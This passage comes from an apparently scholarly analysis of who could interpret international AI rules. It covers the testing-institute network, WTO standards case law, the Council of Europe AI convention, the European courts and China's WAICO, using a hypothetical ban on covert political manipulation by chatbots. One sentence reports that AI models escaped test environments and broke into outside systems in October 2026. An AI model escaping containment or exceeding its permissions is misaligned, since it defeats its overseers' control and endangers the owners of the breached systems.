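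The document excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which a rule on manipulation would need most. It also excludes the interpretation of results, although the network originally planned shared approaches to interpreting tests. Members have continued to work on some of the gaps. Singapore, Canada and France published companion papers in 2026, and the network intends to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

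### Binding by reference

Technical guidance can become binding without giving any authority to those who wrote it. A legislature can require companies to test their models "in accordance with" a named document, or a ministry can put the same requirement in a purchasing contract. The duty then comes from the law or the contract, and a national court interprets it.

If a law refers to the July 2026 edition of the guidance, the legislature knows what it has adopted, but if it refers to the guidance "as amended", the institutes can change companies' duties by editing the document, without a vote in parliament. Some constitutions limit this kind of delegation.

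Uptake has been modest so far. Australia published the guidance on a government website in July 2026 (Australian Department of Industry, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the network's multilingual test as evidence that safeguards can weaken in other languages (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, 2026). The most promising link is with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires tests to have "external validity". NAAIMES explains that term as whether results under test conditions hold in the real world. A company unsure what the code requires might well use this explanation, though the code does not direct companies to it.

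### Codex and the Sardines case

Trade law provides another route, and the classic example is a standard for canned sardines. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's food and health agencies, writes food standards that countries are free to ignore. Its sardine standard, Codex Stan 94, was adopted in 1978 and covers 21 species. Sellers may use the plain name "sardines" only for *Sardina pilchardus*, which is found around Europe. They may call the others "X sardines", where X is a country, an area, the species or its common name. The name must follow "the law and custom of the country in which the product is sold" and not mislead the consumer.

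A stricter European Community regulation of 1989 reserved the name for *Sardina pilchardus* alone. Peru, which exports a Pacific species, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, relying on article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. That article requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to pursue a legitimate objective.

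The Europeans made several reasonable objections. According to the WTO Appellate Body's report, *European Communities* (2002), they argued that the trade agreement applied only to new regulations and that theirs was older than the agreement. They also argued that an international standard should count only if governments had adopted it by consensus. Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names* adds their complaint that only a small number of countries had approved the standard in this case.

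The Europeans lost before a panel in May 2002 and again on appeal in September. The Appellate Body held that a standard does not need consensus to qualify, according to a summary by the legal database InforMEA. It corrected the panel by placing the burden on Peru to prove that the Codex standard was effective and appropriate, but found that Peru had done so. The two sides notified a settlement on 25 July 2003, according to USTR's *Trade Description of Sardines*, and the Europeans began to allow "sardines" on other species if the label also gave the scientific name.

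A standard that bound nobody in 1978 helped to overturn a European law because governments later signed a trade agreement that gave such standards legal weight. The WTO's judges interpreted the standard, and the Codex Commission gained no power to interpret its own text. In a footnote, the Appellate Body observed that the printed standard differed slightly from the version Peru had submitted, in the clause about "X sardines".

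The case also shows how an interpreter can limit local customization. The Europeans read the clause on law and custom as letting a country require a species' common name without the word "sardines". The panel disagreed, finding that a country could choose among the permitted forms of "X sardines" but could not use its own custom to drop "sardines".

The network's guidance would probably not get the same treatment. In a 2012 ruling on dolphin-safe tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body open to all WTO members, and it rejected a standard from a group that countries could join only by invitation. The AI network looks much more like that group than like Codex. There is also some doubt about whether an online chatbot is a product. If it is a service, a different WTO agreement applies, which gives international standards less weight.

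The members could avoid the first problem by taking their guidance to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which is open to national standards bodies from any country. That would take longer, and countries outside the network, including China, would help write the final text.

### What a small network can and cannot do

One argument for the network is that it works faster than a treaty conference would. Its members published points of agreement about two months after San Diego and a finished guide five months after that.

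Any body that interpreted AI rules would also want the members' expertise and their access to companies. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent tests, and Canada's could explain that the models often answered Cantonese prompts in Mandarin. The British institute has published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science*. Microsoft, Google and xAI have backed government-led testing, and Microsoft also plans to work with the network, according to UC Today's *The New Standard*.

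Technical skill alone does not give the network the authority to interpret binding rules. The network covers 35 states, counting all 27 EU countries. China, Russia and India are not among them, and Kenya is the only African member, as *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) points out. Even a treaty among these 35 states would not let them impose an interpretation on the others. Inviting more countries would help, but *Signals in the Noise* cites an analysis by Fort, who found that small groups set standards faster and with more expertise, while legitimacy requires broader ones.

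The other difficulty is the institutes' ties to their governments, because an interpreter of a lasting rule should give roughly the same answer after an election as before it. Ministries have already renamed and redirected some of the institutes that work for them, and the American center openly promotes US interests in the network. This is normal for a government office but would be a serious defect in a judge.

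Some scientists want a body with a firmer mandate. In October 2026, after AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The letter calls for an international body to standardize alignment and containment practices and to keep a record of failures, which developers would have to report. This record would supply evidence about breaches, but the letter does not call for the body to have the power to interpret treaties.

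### The test dispute before the network

The network has no procedure for complaints, but the complaining state could ask a friendly institute to test the ordering state's chatbots. The institute would have to test the whole deployed system, as the UN panel advises. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's companion paper, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), argues for the same approach.

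Before grading the answers to 1,000 election questions, for example, the evaluators would need a precise definition of covert manipulation, as NAAIMES recommends. One team might define it as leaving out every opposition newspaper without telling the user. Another might also require evidence that the omission changes people's opinions. The chatbots could fail under the first definition and pass under the second, so the choice of definition would largely determine the result.

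A notice to users would raise the problem of warnings again. If the evaluators followed the guide under which the fake-news video was acceptable, a line such as "sources limited by law" might be enough for a pass, however one-sided the answers were. The result could be a fail if they were as strict as the annotator who rejected the DNA advice. Automated grading would not remove the doubt. If its grades differed from people's as often as they did in the agent tests, they would differ on 150 to 410 of the 1,000 answers.

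The ordering state could ignore the result. If it were outside the network, it would cite the American aim of countering authoritarian influence as evidence that the test was political. If it were a member, it could stay out of the exercise, as the United States apparently did twice.

Members could give the test more weight by writing it into the treaty. They might follow the form of the sardine standard and let each country choose a chatbot's sources under its own law and custom, as long as the chatbot does not mislead users. The network could then publish a method for checking whether users notice and understand a disclosure. The state that gave the order would probably have to add a clear notice, but whoever the treaty named as its interpreter would still have to decide whether the list could stay.

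## The Council of Europe's AI convention and Europe's courts

Unlike the UN panel and the testing institutes, the Council of Europe has a treaty on AI. The organization is separate from the European Union (EU), although all 27 EU countries are members. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Argentina, had joined the negotiations.

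The convention has no court of its own, but the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg can give binding rulings on AI under other laws.

### What the convention requires

Each party must take measures to keep AI systems consistent with its human rights obligations. Under article 5, it must also take measures that seek to protect its democratic processes, including people's fair access to public debate and their "ability to freely form opinions". Other articles set out principles on dignity, transparency and accountability. Each party must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The party must also report to the other parties within two years of joining.

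The convention creates no new human rights. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) describes it as a way to apply the parties' existing obligations to AI. By design, the parties have a lot of freedom in how they do this. They must "adopt or maintain" measures, so an existing law may be enough, and some measures can be as light as a circular or internal guidance. The measures must match the severity and probability of the harm, but each party assesses the risk and balances the competing interests for itself.

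The rules are looser still for private companies. A party must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it only has to "address risks and impacts" and declare how it will do so. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main duties to companies. Ukraine chose the alternative, "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones. A party can amend its declaration at any time.

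The convention does not cover national defense or most research on AI systems that are not yet available for use. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Ordinary police work does not qualify for this exemption. The convention does not name anybody to check whether a government's security claim is genuine.

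### Signed by many, ratified by one

The convention is not yet in force. According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, 20 states and the EU have signed it, but only the EU has ratified it. The states include Britain, Switzerland, Ukraine, Canada, Japan and the United States.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts toward the five but not toward the three. A waiting period of at least three months follows, so even if four more ratifications arrived in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before 1 April 2027. Until it does, the signatories only have to avoid acts that would defeat its purpose.

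The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026). The EU's member governments had given their approval on 21 April (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026).

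None of the 27 EU countries has signed separately, but under the EU's founding treaties, agreements the EU concludes also bind its members. In its declaration on companies, the EU promised to apply the convention's main duties through the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The convention will therefore change little for European companies at first.

### What the Conference of the Parties may do

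Article 23 sets up a Conference of the Parties and lists what the parties consult about, including "making specific recommendations concerning the interpretation and application of this Convention". This gives the Conference an express role in interpretation, which the UN panel and the network of institutes do not have. The explanatory report confirms that the Conference may propose a reading of a particular term, as the word "specific" suggests. But the parties only "consult" and make "recommendations".

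In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe describes these recommendations as not legally binding, but says they may be seen as a joint opinion of the parties, which each party should take into account in good faith. It cautions that the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, though this hardly matters here because the word "recommendations" already implies that they are not binding. A judge could still give weight to a recommendation that every party supported, as a later agreement on the treaty's meaning, but would give much less to one adopted over the ordering state's objection.

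The convention has no voting rule for recommendations, so it is unclear whether the Conference could adopt one over an objection. The Conference has to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention entering into force. Those rules will presumably also settle how many votes the EU has, which matters a great deal if 27 countries take part through a single party.

The Conference can also help settle disputes. Article 29, the dispute clause, covers disputes about "interpretation or application" and refers both kinds to the Conference. A government could object that article 23 provides for the "friendly settlement of disputes related to the application of this Convention" without mentioning interpretation there, but article 29 would probably defeat that objection. Both states must agree before the Conference gets involved, and its help is only consultative.

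Under article 29, parties in dispute "shall seek a settlement" through negotiation "or any other peaceful means of their choice". They must try to settle the dispute, but they don't have to succeed. "Their choice" means a joint choice, and under the explanatory report every procedure depends on the agreement of the states concerned. If two parties still disagree, the convention provides no further step, and each can keep its own interpretation.

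Some parties may also be able to take disputes to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Norway and Switzerland, for example, have both accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance over legal disputes with states that have done the same. If both ratified the AI convention, one could try to sue the other at the ICJ. The respondent would argue that article 29 requires a new agreement on how to settle the dispute, and the judges would have to decide that first. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s and has not made another.

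### Could the Conference gain more authority?

The Conference can propose amendments but cannot adopt them. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of all 46 member states, must approve an amendment, and then every party must accept it. Under the Jaworzina principle, the Conference therefore cannot interpret the convention authoritatively on its own.

The parties to the AI convention could use a protocol to appoint an interpreter. The Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention on biomedicine offers a model. Its Article 29 lets a party's government, or the committee of the parties, ask the European Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion on what the convention means. In response to the first request, on involuntary psychiatric treatment, the court confirmed that it had this power but declined in 2021 to answer the questions because it considered them outside the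 power's scope.

The negotiators of the AI convention did not copy that clause. Adding it now would be awkward for the parties outside Europe. Each state that has joined the older human rights convention has a judge on the Strasbourg court, but Canada and Japan would be asking a court on which they have no judge to interpret their obligations. The EU has no judge there either, because it has not joined the human rights convention.

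### The EU Court of Justice

The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg could interpret the AI convention in a way that binds the EU's 27 member states. In 1974, in a case about duties on Greek wine, it held that a treaty concluded by the EU becomes part of EU law once in force, so the court can interpret it. The same will apply to the AI convention when it enters into force.

Most questions would come from national courts. Any court in an EU country can ask the Court of Justice what a provision of EU law means, and a court of last resort generally must ask if the meaning is in doubt. The answer binds the court that asked, and other EU courts follow it. The European Commission can also sue a member state for breaking EU law. A member state can sue another but rarely does, and it must go to the Commission first.

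The EU's Court of Justice can enforce its rulings with fines, which few international bodies can do. In 2021 it ordered Poland to pay 1 million euros a day for failing to comply with an order on the country's disciplinary system for judges. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds.

The Court of Justice also protects its role as the interpreter of EU law. In 2001 Ireland took Britain, then an EU member, to arbitration under the UN law of the sea convention over a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield. The Commission sued Ireland, and in 2006 the court ruled that Ireland had broken EU law by taking the dispute to arbitration. The EU was a party to the convention, so much of the dispute concerned EU law, which only the Court of Justice may interpret in a case between member states.

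Under article 27 of the AI convention, EU members apply EU rules among themselves, as long as this does not undermine the convention's purpose or its full application to other parties. According to the explanatory report, these rules include court decisions. Two EU countries that disagreed about the convention would therefore probably have to settle the matter at the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg, not in the convention's Conference of the Parties.

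Parties outside the EU do not have to accept what the Luxembourg court decides about the convention. Norway and Japan could read article 5 differently, and the convention's only procedure for reconciling the readings is the Conference's recommendations. Under the explanatory report, the convention still applies in full between EU countries and other parties, but the report does not specify whose reading applies when their readings differ.

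### The AI Act and the Commission's guidelines

The AI Act already applies in part, and it binds companies directly. Since February 2025, article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

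Almost every part of that ban needs interpretation, and the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on it. The Commission published them on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply. They discuss physical, psychological, financial and economic harm at some length, but state that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Guidelines can still shape what companies do. The AI Act puts duties on developers of "general-purpose" models but does not specify how large a model must be to qualify. In July 2025 the Commission's guidelines proposed, as an indicative test, that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They also suggested that a company that modifies another's model becomes responsible as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original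 training compute. Lawyers now plan around these numbers, although legislators never voted on them.

A court can ignore the guidelines. In 2012, the Court of Justice held that national authorities and courts were not bound by a similar document, a Commission notice describing which agreements between companies are too minor to concern competition law. The travel company Expedia had relied on the notice after the French authorities fined it over a joint venture with the national railway.

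The Commission's guidelines and the Conference's recommendations thus have a similar legal status, since neither binds a judge. But the Commission also enforces the rules on general-purpose models and can fine their developers, so a company that departs from the guidelines risks a fine if the Commission disagrees. The Conference has no such power over a government that ignores its advice.

### The European Court of Human Rights

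The Strasbourg court interprets the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, to which all 46 members of the Council of Europe are parties. The court's jurisdiction covers every question about the meaning of that convention, and a state must obey a final judgment in a case against it. The court has no jurisdiction to decide disputes under the AI convention.

The court has nevertheless ruled on AI. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin traveled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found pictures of this on social media, apparently used facial recognition to identify him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for not giving notice of a demonstration. On 4 July 2023 the Strasbourg court found unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. It considered the use of such intrusive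 technology against a peaceful protester incompatible with a democratic society.

Russia did not comply. By the time of the judgment, the Council of Europe had expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine, and the Russian parliament had passed a law against enforcing the court's new rulings. The judgment was binding only on Russia, but it was still useful to other governments' lawyers, who now know roughly what the court requires of police facial recognition.

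The AI convention may indirectly influence the Strasbourg court's rulings. In a 2008 case about a Turkish trade union, the court held that it could use other treaties to interpret the human rights convention, even ones the state concerned had not ratified. It could therefore consult the AI convention's articles on transparency or free opinion when it applies the right to freedom of expression, but it would still be interpreting the human rights convention.

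### Are the duties too vague?

Critics doubt that the AI convention obliges governments to do much. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, argued in 2024 that the choice the treaty gives governments over private companies makes it "not especially legally binding". He thought the national security exemption weakened it further. Scholefield and colleagues list the convention among recent efforts that many researchers find insufficient, and complain that many such initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles.

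The wording supports them. Article 5 requires measures that "seek to" protect democratic processes, so a government whose measures failed completely could still claim to have complied. Transparency must be "adequate" and measures must be "appropriate". The Council of Europe acknowledges in the explanatory report that the principles are general, and says this is deliberate so that states can apply them flexibly as circumstances change.

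The usual reply is that vague duties gain content through interpretation, and European courts provide good evidence for this. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 protects "private life", a term hardly more precise than the AI convention's "adequate transparency". After decades of judgments interpreting that term, the European Court of Human Rights applied it to facial recognition. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice considered whether this covered a credit score that a German agency calculated and a bank then used to refuse a loan. It held that the score itself was a decision if the bank relied on it heavily. The restriction therefore applied to agencies that had considered themselves only suppliers of information.

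These examples depend on courts that people could go to without their government's permission. The AI convention will have such a court for EU countries, and a Slovak case from 2011 suggests how the convention might work there. An environmental group sought to take part in proceedings about hunting brown bears under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights that the EU had joined. The Court of Justice found the relevant article too dependent on national law for the group to enforce directly. But it told the Slovak judges to interpret their procedural law, as far as possible, in line with the treaty's aims. Article 5 of the AI convention would probably have the same kind of effect. It could change how a judge reads an election law even if it doesn't give voters a right to sue.

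Outside the EU, the reply is much weaker. National judges in Britain or Canada might interpret laws in light of the convention, but no common court would correct them if they disagreed. The Conference is probably the best hope for consistent interpretation there, and the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty is an encouraging example. That treaty applies to any "computer system", and in 2012 the committee of its parties adopted a guidance note explaining that the term covers smartphones and tablets. The note was not binding, but governments had little reason to object because they all wanted to investigate crimes involving phones. Governments have real differences of interest over political manipulation, so a note on that subject would be harder to agree on.

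### The test dispute in Europe

Suppose the parties added the hypothetical ban on covert political manipulation to the AI convention as a protocol, with the same Conference and dispute clause, and the EU joined the protocol. The table shows who could then raise the ordering state's source list, and what effect that would have.

| Body | Who could bring the question | What it would interpret | Whom the answer would bind |
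|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of the Parties | Any party; both states must agree before it helps settle their dispute | The ban | Nobody |
| EU Court of Justice | National courts, the Commission or an EU member state | The ban, the AI Act and other EU law | The ordering state, if it is in the EU; other EU courts would follow the reading |
| European Court of Human Rights | Affected voters, newspapers or companies, usually after trying the national courts; another member state | The 1950 human rights convention | The ordering state, if it is in the Council of Europe |
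| European Commission, through guidelines | Nobody has a right to an answer | The AI Act | No court |

In the Conference, the complaining state would do better to avoid calling the matter a dispute, because the ordering state could refuse a request for help in settling one. The complaining state could instead propose a recommendation on the general question of whether an official limit on sources is covert when users cannot see it. The convention does not require the ordering state's consent for that discussion, although the rules of procedure might let that state block the recommendation.

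Both sides would find support in the explanatory report. It gives measures against misinformation as an example of how a government might protect people's ability to form opinions, and the ordering state describes its list as such a measure. But the report also names pluralist and independent media as part of democracy, and warns that AI could make "manipulative content curation" worse. The complaining state would quote these two passages against a list that leaves out the opposition's newspapers.

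The Conference would also have to consider whether the convention covers the company's conduct. The convention applies in full to companies acting on behalf of public authorities, and the explanatory report includes activities that authorities "direct them to act" on. The complaining state would argue that ordering a company to use certain sources counts as directing it. The ordering state would answer that a company obeying the law is not acting for the government, any more than a restaurant is when it follows hygiene rules. The complaining state seems to have the better argument, because the government chose the content of the answers. The Conference could endorse that view in a recommendation, but the ordering state would only have to consider the recommendation in good faith.

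In the EU, a newspaper missing from the list could challenge the order before a national judge, who could ask the Court of Justice what "covertly" means. The court often judges commercial practices by their effect on a reasonably well-informed and observant consumer. If it did the same here, it would probably consider what an ordinary voter notices on the screen, and publishing the order in an official gazette would not make the list lawful. National judges would then have to disregard any part of the order that conflicted with the ban. The Commission could also bring the case itself, and the Court of Justice could suspend the order while considering it.

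The AI Act alone would be a less certain basis. The newspaper would have to show that the omissions changed people's decisions and caused significant harm. A vote is a decision, but it is hard to prove that a list changed it, and the Commission's guidelines concentrate on other kinds of harm. The Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, but a voter would not learn from this that somebody has limited the sources.

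The Strasbourg judges would ask whether the order had a clear basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. They would not discuss the word "covertly". The court has accepted a fairly wide range of applicants in such cases. In 2015 it accepted a complaint from three Turkish legal academics who had used YouTube for their work before a court order blocked it, so voters who rely on chatbots for election news might also be able to bring a complaint. In 2020 it ruled in favor of Russian opposition websites that the authorities had blocked entirely.

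The ordering state could cite a July 2025 ruling in its defence. Three former British members of parliament had complained that their government did too little about Russian interference in elections. The judges rejected the complaint and left governments wide discretion over how to respond to such threats. The Strasbourg court might well uphold a list that covered only questions about polling dates and voting rules and came with a notice to users. It probably would not uphold one that secretly removed the opposition's newspapers from every political answer, since a government could fight false claims without hiding its critics.

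If the ordering state were Canada or Japan, its voters could not take the case to either court. The Court of Justice could still interpret the ban for the EU, but Canada or Japan would not be obliged to follow that interpretation.

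## The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a China-sponsored body in Shanghai with a council that can take decisions. Unlike the Council of Europe's convention, its founding agreement apparently contains no duties on AI.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual AI conference. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents it as a response to developing countries that want to narrow the gap in access to technology. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said at the time that the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*).

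### Members and legal status

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, among them Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman counted 38 founding members on 9 November but did not name the latest one (Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026)).

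SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, lists the first 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU country. Kenya is the only one that also belongs to the network of testing institutes. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Adding up standard figures for each country puts both shares at about 40%.

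China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *Roundup*, 2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. On 18 November Russia published a decree accepting the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). China therefore probably keeps the official record of who has joined. Neither government announced that the agreement was in force, and China still described the organization as under preparation in November. Most of the "founding members" may have only signed the agreement, and so may not be parties yet.

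### What the agreement provides

The summaries from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and SESEC describe the agreement's aims and organs, but not its articles on voting, members' duties, amendment, interpretation or disputes. On those points one can only infer from the summaries and from similar organizations.

The Council makes the decisions and the Secretariat carries them out. The Council may also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. SESEC gives three priorities for the organization's work: helping developing countries build skills through training and joint research, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and supporting the UN's efforts, including the Global Digital Compact.

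The agreement's stated aim is to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". This gives the organization a purpose but does not tell a government or a company what to do. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) similarly makes the highest possible level of health for all peoples the organization's objective, and a country does not breach that clause if it has a severe flu season. Unless the agreement contains duties that both summaries leave out, it has no constraint on AI for anyone to interpret.

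The Council will still have to interpret the agreement itself. For example, SESEC writes that any state can join. If Kosovo applied, somebody would have to decide whether it is a state, and Serbia, a founding member, does not recognize it. In 1962 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) observed that each UN organ must, at least in the first place, determine its own jurisdiction, and WAICO's Council will presumably do the same. But deciding Kosovo's application would not give the Council authority over what a chatbot may tell a voter.

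Whether the Council can make the final decision on the meaning of even its own agreement depends on the dispute clause, and China has helped found organizations with very different dispute clauses. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is a regional security group, and all of its ten members except India have signed the WAICO agreement. Its charter leaves disputes about the charter's meaning to consultation and negotiation. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in 2016, has a much stronger clause. Its directors decide questions about the meaning of its founding articles, and any member can appeal to the board of governors, which represents all members and whose ruling is final.

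So China has already accepted a final interpreter in an organization it hosts, at least for a bank's rules. If WAICO's members wanted one for AI rules, they could also follow the model of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its founding agreement gives two bodies, each made up of all the members, exclusive authority to adopt interpretations by a three-fourths majority, but they may not use this power to undermine the rules on amendment (South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026)).

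### Guidelines and standards

WAICO is more likely to influence the meaning of AI rules through guidelines than through a treaty clause. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonizing technical standards among WAICO's main functions. Dong (2026), in *外交部：将推动世界人工智能合作组织尽早启动运转*, quotes a Chinese spokesman who wants countries to coordinate their governance rules as well as their standards.

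Suppose a working group drafts a guideline against covert political manipulation by chatbots and the Council adopts it. Some members copy it into their election laws, and others into the contracts under which ministries buy software. An official in one of those ministries asks the Secretariat in Shanghai whether "covertly" includes an official list of sources. The Secretariat replies, and gives the same reply to the next official who asks. After a few years, it has issued a body of answers that nobody voted on. The answers aren't binding, but a ministry with few AI specialists would probably follow them, and SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities.

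Under the Jaworzina principle, the Council could interpret its own guideline authoritatively because it could also rewrite the guideline. The Secretariat could do so only if the Council delegated the power. Even the Council's interpretation would not bind members while the guideline remained voluntary.

Members could change that by giving the Council a power like the WHO's. The WHO's assembly can adopt regulations on certain subjects, such as the international spread of disease, and these bind every member that does not reject them in time. The Council could then adopt an AI constraint without a new treaty. But a state that objected could opt out, and the ordering state in the test dispute surely would.

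WAICO might do better than the testing institutes in a trade dispute. If it admits any state on equal terms, it would more easily meet the tuna ruling's requirement that a standards body be open to all WTO members. Taiwan belongs to the WTO and could hardly join WAICO, but that might not disqualify WAICO's standards. Taiwan cannot join the Codex food standards commission either, and the Europeans still lost the sardines case over a Codex standard. WAICO would also need recognized activities in standardization, and it has not yet published a standard.

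The matching platform may become more influential than any of these documents. If a government gets its public chatbot through WAICO, the developer will already have decided in practice what "manipulation" covers by choosing what the chatbot leaves out. Many of those developers would presumably be Chinese. SESEC compares the organization with China's Belt and Road program of foreign investment and leaves open whether it will produce real pluralism or the "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

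### Sovereignty and civilizational diversity

According to SESEC, the organization respects national sovereignty and civilizational diversity. Both principles seem to conflict with a constraint that applies everywhere, but sovereignty is easier to reconcile with one. In 1921 Germany refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying munitions to Poland, through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. Germany argued that it had to be free to protect its neutrality. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923, reasoning that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by accepting a treaty duty, because the ability to accept such duties is part of being sovereign. A WAICO member could likewise accept a ban on covert manipulation without giving up its sovereignty.

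"Civilizational diversity" is harder to reconcile with a universal rule, because it can be read to mean that words like "manipulation" properly have different meanings in different places. Adapting a chatbot's manners to local custom does no harm, but if each government may also decide what counts as manipulating its own citizens, the ban no longer has a fixed meaning. If the phrase appeared in the same treaty as the ban, an interpreter would have to give it weight, which would usually favor the government that wanted more discretion.

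China's own policy contains something like a universal rule on this subject. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which SESEC treats as the groundwork for WAICO, opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion" and spreading disinformation. The rule appears in a passage about respecting other countries' sovereignty and staying out of their internal affairs. In that context, the victim of manipulation seems to be a state and the culprit is usually abroad, so a government that limits what its own voters can learn from a chatbot would not obviously be breaking the rule.

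### The case for a new organization

WAICO's supporters have a strong argument that many developing countries had little part in writing the existing rules. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI found that seven countries had joined all seven of the prominent international initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, had joined none. None of the eleven non-member countries that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention was African. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought WAICO could become a leading international institution and offered to host its first meeting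 in Astana (Aq Zhaiyq's *Токаев предложил провести в Астане первое заседание Всемирной организации по ИИ*).

A constraint on AI would need the agreement of Ethiopia and Indonesia even if they had no part in writing it, and they may be more willing to accept an interpreter whose members they helped choose.

However, a seat on the Council does not guarantee a country a role in drafting. China proposed the organization, hosts it, ratified first and has by far the largest AI industry among the members. If Chinese engineers write most of the guidelines and the other members approve them, developing countries will have gone from rules written by several powerful authors to rules written by one. The early working groups will be a fair test of this. It would be encouraging if, say, Brazil or Kenya led one and China accepted a text it had not written.

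Chinese officials do not present WAICO as a replacement for the UN. Dong quotes the spokesman as saying that China has always wanted AI governance to proceed within the UN framework. If that remains the policy, China would struggle to justify a claim that WAICO's Council may interpret AI rules for non-member countries.

### The test dispute before the Council

Under the current agreement, the complaining state could at most raise the source list for discussion. The Council would have a rule to apply if both states were members and the members had added the ban on covert political manipulation through a binding protocol.

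The ordering state would first appeal to sovereignty, arguing that few matters are more internal than an election and that no foreign power is involved. It could also cite restrictions on news sources in China, the host, and in the EU. In 2021 China's internet regulator published a list of 1,358 news outlets whose reports other websites may republish, which no longer included the respected business magazine Caixin. The EU has banned the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting there since 2022. The complaining state would reply that people can see which outlets a government has approved or removed under those measures, but a voter reading a chatbot's answer cannot tell that anything is missing. It would add that the agreement is people-centered by its own description and promises trustworthy AI, and that a tool with hidden limits is neither.

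The second argument is stronger on the word "covertly", but the voting rule might decide the case. If the Council works like the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, it adopts decisions only when no member objects, and the ordering state would object. That organization doesn't count a member's vote on its own suspension or expulsion, so a government can lose its seat over its own objection, but it cannot be outvoted on what the charter means. Under a clause like the investment bank's, a majority could rule against the ordering state, but it probably wouldn't. China, Russia, Iran, Vietnam and Cuba all restrict political news, and a broad reading of the ban would put their own rules in doubt.

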